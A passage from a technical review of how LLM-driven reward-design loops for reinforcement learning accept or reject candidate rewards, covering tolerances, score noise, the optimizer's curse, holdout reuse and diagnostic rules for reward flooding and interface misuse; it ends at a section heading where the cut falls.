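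A fixed target can't drift because it doesn't depend on earlier candidates. Requiring candidates to beat the no-holding score would also have ruled out Gemini's bus policy.

The difficulty is choosing a good target. In *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025), the user either sets a minimum success rate or uses the rate achieved with the benchmark reward, and the loop refines the candidate until it reaches that target. On a pole-balancing task, policies trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those trained on the language model's unrefined rewards. Using the benchmark's success rate as the target would have accepted rewards far worse than those the model could write on its first try.

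A target can also be too easy to pass because of how the experimenters measure it. Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, had language models write rewards for routing data through 140 satellites. Their system, LARGE, stops searching when a candidate delivers more data per second than an expert-designed reward.

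To save computation, they trained each candidate for only 0.2 seconds during the search, and the system met the target by the third iteration. They then trained new policies for a full second on the chosen rewards and tested them for 12 seconds. Over ten runs, the rewards from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,324 and 1,410 megabits per second, compared with 1,452 for the expert reward. Scores varied enough between runs that the gap between the Claude Opus 4.6 reward and the expert reward could be due to chance, but neither model's reward kept the lead that had ended the search.

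The table compares these rules with those of other systems. The incumbent is the reward the loop currently holds. ROSKA is a published method that also reuses part of the previous best policy, and ERA is the name of two recipes that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* builds from simple parts.

| System | Comparison score | When a candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bus-holding loop | Last accepted score | It is at most 10% worse |
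| MLREF | Best so far | It is worse by no more than a set margin |
| Eureka | Other candidates in the round | It has the highest score |
| REvolve | Mean of one island | It at least equals the mean |
| ROSKA | Incumbent | It is better; otherwise the model writes more |
| ERA | Incumbent | It is the round's best and beats the incumbent |
| VIRAL | Chosen success rate, or the benchmark reward's | It reaches that rate; otherwise the model revises it |
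| LARGE | Expert reward's score | It is higher, which ends the search |

Under a strict rule such as ERA's, the last accepted score is also the best so far. The choice between comparing with one or the other matters only if the loop can accept a candidate that scores lower.

Unlike the bus study, ROSKA and ERA also start each new policy from an earlier one. A candidate might therefore beat the incumbent because its reward is better or because its policy has had more total training.

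Eureka's rule for carrying a reward forward relies on each round producing at least one decent candidate, which may not happen. When Yu and colleagues replaced their refiner with a rule that kept the best of several candidates, the final policy averaged 2,190 seconds, compared with 1,336 for their own method. The size of the gap means little with only one test seed, but the poor result shows that picking the best candidate in every round doesn't guarantee a good final policy.

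### How much is 10%?

A tolerance is too large if it accepts losses that people would care about. In the single-line bus test, the best learned policy averages 1,343 seconds, 3.7% below the 1,395 seconds of the best hand-designed reward. A 10% tolerance is more than twice that difference. After a score of 1,343 seconds, a candidate would pass with up to 1,478, so a single step could erase the entire advantage over the expert's reward. The best policy saves 264 seconds per trip compared with no holding, and the next reward could lose about half of that and still pass.

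The same 10% tolerance would be even looser in the two-line system. There, Yu and colleagues' policy cut average travel time by 3.14% compared with no holding, and the simple feedback rule cut it by 1.69%. A policy that never held a bus could therefore directly replace the best one they found.

Optimisation researchers often use much smaller tolerances. *An application of the Threshold Accepting metaheuristic for curriculum based course timetabling* (2008) compared tolerances of 0%, 1% and 2% for university timetables, where the score is the total of penalty points. The 1% tolerance gave the best average results on most of the test problems, which shows that a small tolerance can work better than either none or a larger one. There is no reason to expect 1% to be right for reward design too, particularly since chance affects a trained policy's score much more than a timetable's.

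The timetabling study used a percentage partly because the tolerance then tightens automatically. As the penalty total falls towards zero, 1% of it becomes tiny and the search becomes nearly strict. Travel time can't fall close to zero under any controller, so 10% of it is 161 seconds at the no-holding score and still 134 seconds at the best score. A tolerance in seconds would be easier to relate to what passengers notice.

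A percentage tolerance can also fail when scores are negative. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, where higher scores are better, a four-legged robot scores −2.05 when it trains on a sparse reward. If the new score must be at least 90% of the old one, it has to be −1.85 or better, which is higher than the old score. A fixed margin, such as "no more than 0.2 lower", avoids the problem.

### Average gains and worst cases

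*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains the most direct test of selection rules. It starts from three methods, Eureka, RDA and CARD. CARD writes one reward per round and doesn't rank them. The paper measures the effect of switching on each of 30 design choices on nine robot tasks, with five seeds per combination. To put the tasks on one scale, it divides each change in score by the baseline's standard deviation on that task.

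Three of the 30 choices concern the best reward so far: building the next round on it, selecting from all rounds instead of only the latest, and returning it at the end. None of these showed a clear average benefit. Only four choices showed one: giving the designer model a history of four turns, summarising its feedback, scoring candidates by task success, and evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward.

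Keeping a loop's best reward is still worthwhile, because it limits the worst case, and the experiment measured only the average gain. Suppose one search in twenty ends with a bad revision that cuts the success rate from 80% to 20%, and the other nineteen end on their best reward. Returning the best would restore the bad search to 80%, but it would raise the average success rate by only three percentage points. More than three-quarters of groups of five seeds would contain no bad search, so an experiment of this size could easily miss the benefit. Someone who runs one search and deploys the result has good reason to keep the best reward.

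The result also provides little evidence about tolerances, because none of the 30 choices varied the tolerance. Eureka and RDA generated eight candidate rewards per round in this study, so a round was less likely to produce only bad rewards than one in a one-candidate loop like the bus study's.

ERA keeps its incumbent unless a candidate beats it, and its two versions ranked first and second overall, ahead of all six published methods. But ERA also makes four other changes to RDA, so we can't tell from the ranking how much this rule contributed.

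A further experiment in the paper suggests that keeping a record of the best reward may provide much of the benefit of an acceptance test. The researchers gave Eureka 16 candidates on each of ten tasks and varied how these were divided, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. With one candidate per round, Eureka has no alternatives to choose from, so it builds on every revision, good or bad. Yet on seven of the ten tasks, the best policy from each search performed similarly under all the arrangements. On the other three, the single round of 16 did worst and more rounds helped.

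A chain of unfiltered revisions can do well if someone keeps its best result. If Yu and colleagues had done this, some of the 13% gap they attributed to the refiner might have disappeared.

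## Random variation in scores: wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Each score is one draw from a range of possible scores, although the discussion of comparison scores and tolerances treated scores as exact. An acceptance test can therefore make two kinds of error: passing a reward whose true loss exceeds the tolerance (a wrong acceptance), or failing one whose true loss is within it (a wrong rejection).

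### Reward, training seed and test seed

The loop has three sources of randomness. The designer model may write a different reward each time it receives the same prompt. The training seed determines the network's starting weights and the agent's early exploration, so the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. The test seed determines the conditions the finished policy faces, such as when passengers arrive at a bus stop.

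Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, split the variance of a policy's final score J into two parts, where f is the reward that trained it:

Var[J] = Var_f( E[J | f] ) + E_f( Var[J | f] )

The variation in scores combines differences in average score between rewards with differences in score between runs that share a reward.

The researchers estimated these parts with a crossed design. For each of four tasks, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 write five rewards and trained a policy on each reward with each of the same five seeds, which gave 25 policies per task. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent on a grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar puzzle set along a corridor. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward. The table gives each source's share of the variance, with 95% intervals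 in brackets.

| Task | Which reward | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The remainder includes cases where a seed suits one reward but not another, along with any other noise.

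If an acceptance test scores each reward twice, with different training seeds, the reward's share of the variance is the correlation to expect between the two scores. The score from one run depends almost entirely on the reward on DoorKey but very little on Hopper, where you would have to average about 13 runs of each reward before real differences between rewards made up half the variance of the averages.

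The intervals are so wide that only the DoorKey result is firm. A low share can also mean that the five rewards were about equally good, so confusing them does little harm. But a test based on one run can't distinguish that case from one where noise hides the difference between good and bad rewards.

Results also vary between whole searches. Wang and colleagues' default refinement method averaged 86.7% success on KeyCorridor over ten seeds, but smaller reruns with three to five seeds averaged 71%, 55% and 40%. The bus study ran only one search per arm, which is another reason to doubt its test of its refiner.

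### A worked example from the bus line

Yu and colleagues tested their cold-start policy with 30 test seeds. Average travel time had a mean of 1,373.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 53.3 seconds. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, that every policy's scores vary by this much, and that the loop tests each policy once.

If the comparison score equals the true mean, a 10% tolerance accepts anything up to 1,510.9 seconds. A candidate that is truly 15% worse averages 1,579.5 seconds, so it should fail. The chance that it passes is

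Φ( (1,510.9 − 1,579.5) / 53.3 ) = Φ(−1.29) ≈ 10%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

Algorithm 2 keeps requesting candidates until one passes, so the 10% error rate compounds. If it tests five candidates that are all truly 15% worse, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The comparison score is also a single draw. If it comes out one standard deviation too high, at 1,426.9 seconds, the limit rises to 1,569.5 seconds, and a single candidate that is 15% worse passes about 43% of the time. Averaged over all the values the comparison score might take, the pass rate is about 19%.

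Wrong rejections mirror these figures. A candidate that is truly 5% worse, and so within the tolerance, fails about 10% of the time when the comparison score is at its mean and about 43% of the time when that score came out one standard deviation too low. The loop then trains with acceptable rewards and discards them, which makes the designer model look unable to write good ones.

Assuming equal variation probably makes the test look more accurate than it is, because weaker controllers on this line tend to have more variable scores. With no holding, the standard deviation was 84 seconds. If the candidate that is 15% worse varied that much, its chance of passing against an accurate comparison score would double to about 21%.

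Results from one test seed can be misleading. On seed 70, the study's cold-start policy beat the best expert-designed reward by 108 seconds, but its average lead over 30 seeds was 22 seconds. If we treat the two sets of tests as independent, the standard error of that average lead is about 16 seconds, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

### What more test seeds can fix

Averaging over n test seeds divides the standard deviation of a policy's score by √n. With 30 seeds, a standard deviation of 53.3 seconds falls to 9.7 seconds. If the loop averages both the candidate's score and the comparison score over 30 seeds, the pass rate for a candidate that is 15% worse falls from 19% to about one in a million. With 10 seeds, it falls to about 0.3%.

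Ten test episodes per candidate would add only about a seventh to the simulated hours in the single-line study, where each candidate trains for 70 episodes.

More test seeds don't reduce the variation that comes from training. If someone trains one policy per reward and averages its score over n test seeds, the variance of the result is

σ²_train + σ²_test / n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. Yu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, so their results can't show how large the first term is. Suppose it matched the variation between test seeds, with a standard deviation of 53.3 seconds. A reward that was truly 15% worse would then pass about 20% of the time even with 30 test seeds per policy, and no number of test seeds could bring the rate below 19%.

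How much training luck matters depends on what people do with the result. If a bus operator deploys the exact policy that the search returned, a thorough test of that policy is enough, even if another training seed would have produced a worse one. Luck does matter if the designer model goes on to revise the reward, or if someone uses the reward to train a new policy, because the new training run may not turn out as well. Judging the reward itself requires training on it several times.

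### Why the best score is too good

A loop that tests many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually overrate it, because the top score is partly luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

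The effect weakens only slowly as the options' true values move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the case where the true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option then has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper reported.

Suppose a loop tests ten equally good policies once each on the bus line. The best score will be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 82 seconds, better than that policy's true average.

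Comparing each candidate with the best score so far prevents drift, but it also keeps the luckiest score as the standard for every later candidate. If the record is 82 seconds better than the record holder's true average, a 10% tolerance accepts scores up to about 1,421 seconds. A candidate exactly as good as the record holder then fails about 19% of the time, and one that is truly 5% worse, which the tolerance should allow, fails about 66% of the time. The loop can avoid most of these wrong rejections by testing the record holder again on new seeds and using the new average as the comparison score.

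Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In the simplest version, where m is the average score of all candidates,

adjusted score = m + w × (score − m)

and w is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, including noise. For scores from single training runs, w is the reward's share of the variance in the crossed design. A DoorKey reward that scores 40 points above average would keep about 38 of those points. A Hopper reward that scores 100 points above average would keep about seven.

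This adjustment gives a more realistic estimate of how good the winner is, and therefore of what the next candidate should have to match. It doesn't change which candidate ranks first if all the scores are equally noisy.

### Using the same test again and again

A loop could run every candidate on the same test seeds, which makes the scores easier to compare. But the designer model revises each reward after receiving the test results, so later rewards can become tailored to those seeds.

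Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied this problem for data that analysts set aside to check their results. A check on such data is reliable if the analyst chose what to check without using the data, which is no longer the case after several rounds of checking and revising.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly this can go in a machine-learning contest where entrants predict hidden labels, each 0 or 1. An entrant submits many random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. With k submissions and n labels, the entrant's apparent error falls below one half by an amount that grows with √(k/n). In a simulation, the combined guess looked much better than chance on the 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard but was no better than chance on 8,000 other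 labels.

One defence is for the test to reveal less in its answers. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the earlier answers fit into b bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ × β, where β is the chance for a candidate chosen without seeing any answers. Ten pass-or-fail results take ten bits and could multiply the error rate by up to 1,024, so β must be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. One of their algorithms, Thresholdout, only confirms that the results on the training data and the held-out data agree when they do, and adds noise to its answer when they don't.

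Running a reward-writing loop this way would be hard, because the designer model needs detailed feedback to find faults. Using one set of seeds for feedback and another for acceptance is better.

Simulators make it easy to test on fresh data because they can generate new seeds at will. Yu and colleagues use a different seed for every training and test episode, so their search never reuses a fixed test set. New seeds help less when the simulation is based on little real data. Yu and colleagues' two-line system uses fare-card records from one Tuesday morning in Beijing, and each seed changes passenger arrival rates by at most 10% from that morning's. A test on thirty seeds therefore covers only small variations of one morning, and other mornings may differ in ways the test can't detect.

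When the search ends, researchers should retrain with the chosen reward on new training seeds and test the result once on new test seeds. In the satellite-routing study, the search stopped because of a candidate's lead, which disappeared in a retest of this kind. The very short training runs during the search may explain much of that, but stopping at the first high score also favours lucky candidates.

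### Paired seeds and confidence bounds

Testing both policies on the same seeds can make a comparison more precise. If a seed produces a busy morning that slows every controller down, the delay largely cancels when we subtract one travel time from the other. For two policies whose scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r, the difference between them has variance

2σ² × (1 − r)

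so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.8 cuts it by 80%.

The same idea works for training seeds. On Hopper, sharing them removes the 30% of variance that comes from the training seed alone, which reduces the runs needed per reward, by the earlier measure, from about 13 to about 9.

Pairing does not always help this much. On seed 70, the bus study's good controllers did better than their 30-seed averages, while the no-holding line and the expert-designed reward did worse than theirs. One seed is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same morning can be easy for a good controller and hard for a weak one.

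A loop can use paired seeds and still draw a new set each round, by running both the candidate's policy and the last accepted policy on that set. The last accepted policy already exists, so this takes extra test episodes but no extra training.

The tolerance test could also take account of its own uncertainty. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, accept a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a chosen floor, ρ₋. With n test results that have a mean X̄ and a standard deviation s, one version of their rule is

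X̄ − t × s / √n ≥ ρ₋

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and depends on δ, the chance of a wrong acceptance that the user will allow. When the results are few or variable, the bound is low and the new policy fails the test. The test therefore favors the old policy when the results are uncertain, whereas the bus study's test doesn't account for uncertainty.

For the bus line, shorter times are better, so the rule needs an upper bound. For each seed i, let

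Dᵢ = T_new,i − 1.10 × T_prev,i

and accept the candidate if

D̄ + t × s_D / √n ≤ 0

where D̄ is the mean of these differences and s_D their standard deviation. With 30 seeds, δ = 5% and no benefit from pairing, the second term is about 25 seconds. A candidate would pass only if its measured loss were below about 8.2%, instead of 10%. With five seeds, it would have to be below about 4.5%, and a candidate that is truly 5% worse would fail more than half the time. With one seed, nobody can calculate s_D, so the rule can't accept anything.

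The t-test assumes that the average of the results is roughly normal. Thomas and colleagues also tried a bound that doesn't need this assumption and a method based on resampling the data. They compared all three in 100,000 trials on simulated data with a few very high values. The bound never made an error, so it was far stricter than necessary. Resampling stayed close to the intended 5% error rate throughout, and the t-test approached it as the sample grew. When they used the methods to improve policies in a simulated task where a weak car must climb a hill, fewer than 0.6% of decisions were wrong acceptances.

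Their guarantee covers one decision at a time. If a search tests two candidates on the same data and returns either one that passes, the error rate can reach 2δ. They avoid this by using one part of the data to choose a single candidate and testing it once on the rest. Over k rounds, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can still reach kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this figure, correcting the original paper, which mistakenly gave 2δ.

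In a loop that retries without limit, the upper bound on the chance of at least one wrong acceptance eventually reaches 100%. With δ = 5% for each test, this takes 20 tests, and GPT-4o's search on the bus line needed 38 rewards. A loop that allows at most ten tests could instead set δ to 0.5% for each, which keeps the total below 5%. With 30 test seeds, this makes each test only slightly stricter, lowering the largest acceptable measured loss from about 8.2% to 7.1%.

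All of this protects against unlucky test seeds. To get the same protection when testing a reward function, the n results must come from separate training runs, which takes far more computation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, where many entries compete on one test set. It maintains a best error so far, R, and a margin, η. When a new entry has a measured error of E, the rule is:

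- if E < R − η, replace R with E, rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
- otherwise, leave R unchanged and show the entrant the old value.

An entrant whose gain is tiny learns only that it was too small, so random guessing reveals little about the hidden labels. With k entries and n test labels, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of entries, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k.

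A second version sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new entry's errors and the best entry's errors. This amounts to a paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. When they reran a real contest with 1,785 entries using this version, the rankings barely changed.

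The Ladder's margin works in the opposite direction from a tolerance, because the Ladder updates only after a clear gain. A loop can use the tolerance to choose which reward the designer model revises next, and the Ladder to choose which reward counts as the best. With 30 test seeds on the bus line and no benefit from pairing, the automatic margin would be about 14 seconds. A lucky score could still become the record, but less often than if any improvement counted.

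The Ladder's mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to such small tests. With ten candidates and 30 seeds, the expression above is about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to be useful. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds, and much the same applies to parallel searches that share a set of test seeds.

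### Spreading training over several candidates

If scores vary mainly because the designer model writes different rewards, the obvious response is to have it write several. Wang and colleagues tried this with three independent rewards. They trained a policy on each for 500 episodes, chose the best reward, and trained a new policy on it for 3,000 episodes. They compared this with using a single reward and with their refinement method, which revises one reward up to three times and could use the same total of 4,500 episodes.

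| Task | One reward | Best of three | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

With ten seeds per method, none of the differences between best-of-three and refinement is statistically clear. On DoorKey, the chance of drawing at least one working reward accounts for the gain from selection. If each reward either solves the task or fails completely, and 58.3% work, at least one of three works with probability 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%. The measured rate is almost the same, which suggests that the short training runs were nearly always enough to identify a working reward. On KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, somewhat above the measured 60%.

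Short runs are less reliable when a good reward produces slow progress at first. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides training into many small turns. It starts one policy for each candidate reward. In each turn it picks a candidate, trains that candidate's policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run, scores the policy on the task's own metric, and updates its estimate of how promising the candidate is. Poor rewards soon get fewer turns, but the method can return to one it dropped too early.

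Several rules can be used to choose which candidate to train next. A greedy rule mostly trains the candidate with the highest scores so far, which works if early scores predict later ones. D³RB, the rule that did best on average, tracks each candidate's total shortfall in score and trains a weaker candidate only until its total shortfall matches that of the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks with rewards written by GPT-4. With a total budget equal to 15 full training runs, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher than those from a method that trained every candidate to the end. They also had ORSO choose among 48 and then 96 rewards for a four-legged robot. The D³RB selection rule consistently found a good one, while the greedier rules depended more on luck in training, and the rewards they chose did not beat the human-designed reward on average.

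The mathematical guarantee for D³RB assumes that one candidate leads at every stage, so it doesn't cover a good reward that starts out behind. ORSO also trains only one policy per reward and returns the one with the highest score. It uses the training budget better than a single pass-or-fail run does, but its winner can still come out on top because of a lucky training seed.

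## Tests that look for known reward faults

When a candidate fails a tolerance test, the score alone doesn't show which line of code to change. Some loops therefore use a second kind of threshold to check training measurements for known signs of particular faults, then pass a diagnosis back to the designer model.

Eureka has an informal version of this. In its prompt, besides giving advice on components that barely change, Ma and colleagues recommend rewriting the whole reward if success stays near zero and rescaling any component that is much larger than the rest. They give no figure for "near zero" or "much larger", so those judgments are left to GPT-4. Wang and colleagues (posted May 2026, revised October 2026) set numerical thresholds for such rules and tested how well those thresholds work.

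### Probe runs and three rules

Most of their evidence comes from MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles that includes DoorKey and KeyCorridor. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for the first puzzle, an agent that reaches the goal earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

and an agent that runs out of steps earns nothing. KeyCorridor uses the same formula but needs more exploration. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* describes an object behind a locked door and a key in another room, with no clue to where.

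The designer model writes code that adds bonuses to this built-in reward. The code can read the agent's position, what the agent is carrying and a text message about the latest event. It can also store information during an episode, so it can give a bonus for picking up the key only once. The prompt suggests one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for each subgoal.

Each new reward gets a short training run of 500 episodes, called a probe. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, revision stops. Otherwise the loop applies three rules:

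| Diagnosis | Mean shaped reward | Success rate | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Learning plateau | Any | 10% to 70% | Over 1,000 probe episodes, with success changing by less than 5 points |

The shaped reward is the built-in reward plus the bonuses. Since a success earns at most 1, a policy that succeeds less than 20% of the time averages less than 0.2 per episode from the built-in reward. If its mean shaped reward is above 0.5, bonuses supplied more than 0.3, which suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses instead of finishing the puzzle.

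The designer model then receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward, any diagnosis and a fixed list of common faults. After at most three revisions, the loop discards the probe policies and trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes.

The loop's only acceptance test is the fixed 95% threshold. Each revision starts from the previous reward even if that reward did worse than the one before it. In the example that Wang and colleagues print in full, the third revision went into the long training run without its own probe.

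### Flooding, misused interfaces and weak bonuses

Wang and colleagues use the term *reward flooding* for bonuses that an agent can collect at every step until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. Fifty such steps add up to as much as the best possible finish, and reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonuses. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

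Another common fault is misusing the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, and the designer model sometimes treated these numbers as compass directions. It also wrote code that read nonexistent information fields. More rarely, it wrote bonuses too small to affect learning.

The researchers labelled 49 rewards that had gone through refinement to find out how often each fault occurred. They counted 23 cases of flooding, 17 of interface misuse and one of weak bonuses, and the other eight were mixed or had no clear fault. Misuse was more common in the grid puzzles and flooding in the robot tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same rewards separately and agreed with the researchers on 35. It found every case of misuse but missed eight of the 23 cases of flooding.

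Those counts cover only rewards that needed repair, but *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for all the rewards that two methods generated on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Of Eureka's rewards, 10.4% led the agent to get a high reward while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave so little guidance that reward and success both stayed near zero. The rates for URDP, a more recent method, were 4.7% and 12.6%. In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors and was rewarded for the scissors being open, so the agent held them slightly open and continued to receive reward.

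Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards in that study had a fault that shows up in a simple comparison of reward with success. That is a good reason to make the comparison, which takes almost no computation once the training run is over.

None of the three rules checks for interface misuse, the most common fault in the grid puzzles. A bonus that depends on a nonexistent field never triggers, like the "magma" penalty in the Minecraft system. If the agent also rarely succeeds, the mean reward stays near zero and the loop reports that the shaping is too weak. The designer model might then double a bonus that the agent can never receive. The fixed list warns about action numbers but not about other kinds of misuse.

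Giving the code more information does not always prevent this. When Wang and colleagues removed the event messages from KeyCorridor, average success over five seeds rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. In the generated code, the designer model had written bonuses for messages that reported progress with irrelevant objects, which may explain the improvement.

### Does the diagnosis help?

In the comparison with best-of-three, refinement beat a single attempt by 39 points on DoorKey-8×8 and by more than 55 on KeyCorridor. Its KeyCorridor results varied widely between seeds. The median seed reached 100%, but one reached only 19% and another 50%.

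Refinement uses up to 1,500 extra training episodes for its probes, so the researchers gave the single-attempt policies the same total number of episodes. On DoorKey-8×8, their success rate barely changed, from 58.3% to 57.9%. On KeyCorridor, it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, which narrowed the gap with refinement but left it considerable.

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions to find out which part of the feedback matters. In the "numbers only" version, the designer model got the success rate, the mean reward and a request for a better function, but no diagnosis or list of faults. The "fixed list" version restored the list but left out the diagnosis.

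| Task | One attempt | Numbers only | Fixed list | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 6.8% | not tested | 24.3% |

Asking for a revision without guidance hardly helped, and on two of the three puzzles it did worse on average than a single attempt. On KeyCorridor, adding the fixed list raised success by 59 points (95% interval 32 to 84). The list is three lines of text and needs no thresholds.

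The evidence for the diagnosis itself is much weaker. Its advantage over the fixed list was 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, and both intervals include zero. Nearly all of the DoorKey gap comes from one seed, where the fixed-list version reached 1% and the full method 100%. The other nine fixed-list seeds averaged about 97%, the same as the full method. Wang and colleagues take the failed seed as a hint that a diagnosis can rescue hard cases, which is possible, but one seed is too little evidence to establish it.

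Six further comparisons used matched prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as designer models. The effects varied with the task and the model, and none of the six remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison because running several makes a chance result more likely. A search over a population of rewards, using the same four model calls and the same number of episodes, was also competitive, as choosing the best of three had been.

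In the printed DoorKey example, the first reward function gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which it held the key with the door still closed. Holding the key for 25 steps without opening the door therefore earned as much as opening it. The next revision removed the per-step term, and success in the probes rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%. The final policy reached 99%.

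Under the published thresholds, none of the three rules could have triggered on any of those probes. All three success rates were too high for the hacking and weakness rules, and 500 episodes were too few for the plateau rule. The designer model seems to have removed the flood either because the fixed list prohibited adding per-step bonuses or because it detected the problem on its own.

Wang and colleagues credit the improvement partly to code that tracks how far the agent has moved across the grid, but in the printed final version this code only updates a stored number and never changes the reward. The reward terms differ from the first version in that the door bonus is slightly larger, the flood is gone, and a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps replaces the penalty for running late.

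### Progress that looks like hacking

The hacking rule can wrongly flag a reward that follows the prompt's advice. The final DoorKey reward, for example, pays 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. Suppose that partway through training, the agent opens the door in every episode but reaches the goal in only one of ten. Its mean reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%, so the loop reports reward hacking, although the agent has learned most of the task and may only need more training.

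Wang and colleagues suspected false alarms of this kind when they removed each rule in turn and reran the method with three seeds per task.

| Task | All rules | No hacking rule | No weakness rule | No plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Removing the hacking rule raised the score on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The paper concludes that the rule had triggered unnecessary revisions that damaged good rewards, and recommends switching it off or raising its cutoff when a probe shows useful progress. It also suggests that the blunt label "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" may lead the designer model to overcorrect.

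The explanation is plausible, but the last column shows that three seeds are too few to establish much. The plateau rule needs more than 1,000 episodes and the probes had 500, so removing it did not change the method, yet KeyCorridor still fell from 71% to 18%. Since two runs of the same method can differ by 53 points, there is little evidence that the hacking rule does harm, based on a 29-point rise, or that the weakness rule helps, based on a 29-point drop on DoorKey-8×8.

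The same accident occurred when they varied the cutoffs, this time with up to five seeds for each setting.

| Cutoff (low / default / high) | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (0.3 / 0.5 / 1.0) | 80% / 94% / 99% | 74% / 53% / 48% |
| Weakness (0.05 / 0.1 / 0.3) | 98% / 94% / 99% | 71% / 53% / 66% |
| Plateau, inactive (0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1) | 80% / 94% / 66% | 100% / 53% / 69% |

The effect of raising the hacking cutoff is uncertain. It seems to help on one puzzle and hurt on the other, but on KeyCorridor the interval for raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 runs from a loss of 55 points to a gain of 47. The only cutoff change whose interval excluded zero was for the plateau rule, which could not fire. Wang and colleagues point this out and treat that rule's rows as a measure of how much results vary between reruns. On that reading, the sweep can't identify a good cutoff for any of the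 rules, and anyone who tunes such thresholds on a handful of runs could mistake variation between reruns for an effect of the cutoff.

### How long to watch

A diagnosis also depends on how much training it is based on. Wang and colleagues tried probes of 300, 500 and 800 episodes, again with three seeds each.

| Task | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
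| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

With 300-episode probes, one DoorKey seed ended at 0%. KeyCorridor succeeded on every seed with 800-episode probes, but it also succeeded on every seed in several of the three-seed reruns with ordinary probes. Longer probes could still plausibly help, because a loop that evaluates a slow-starting reward too early will keep rewriting it. They use 900 more episodes over three probes, a fifth of what the whole procedure normally uses.

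### An alarm that always sounded

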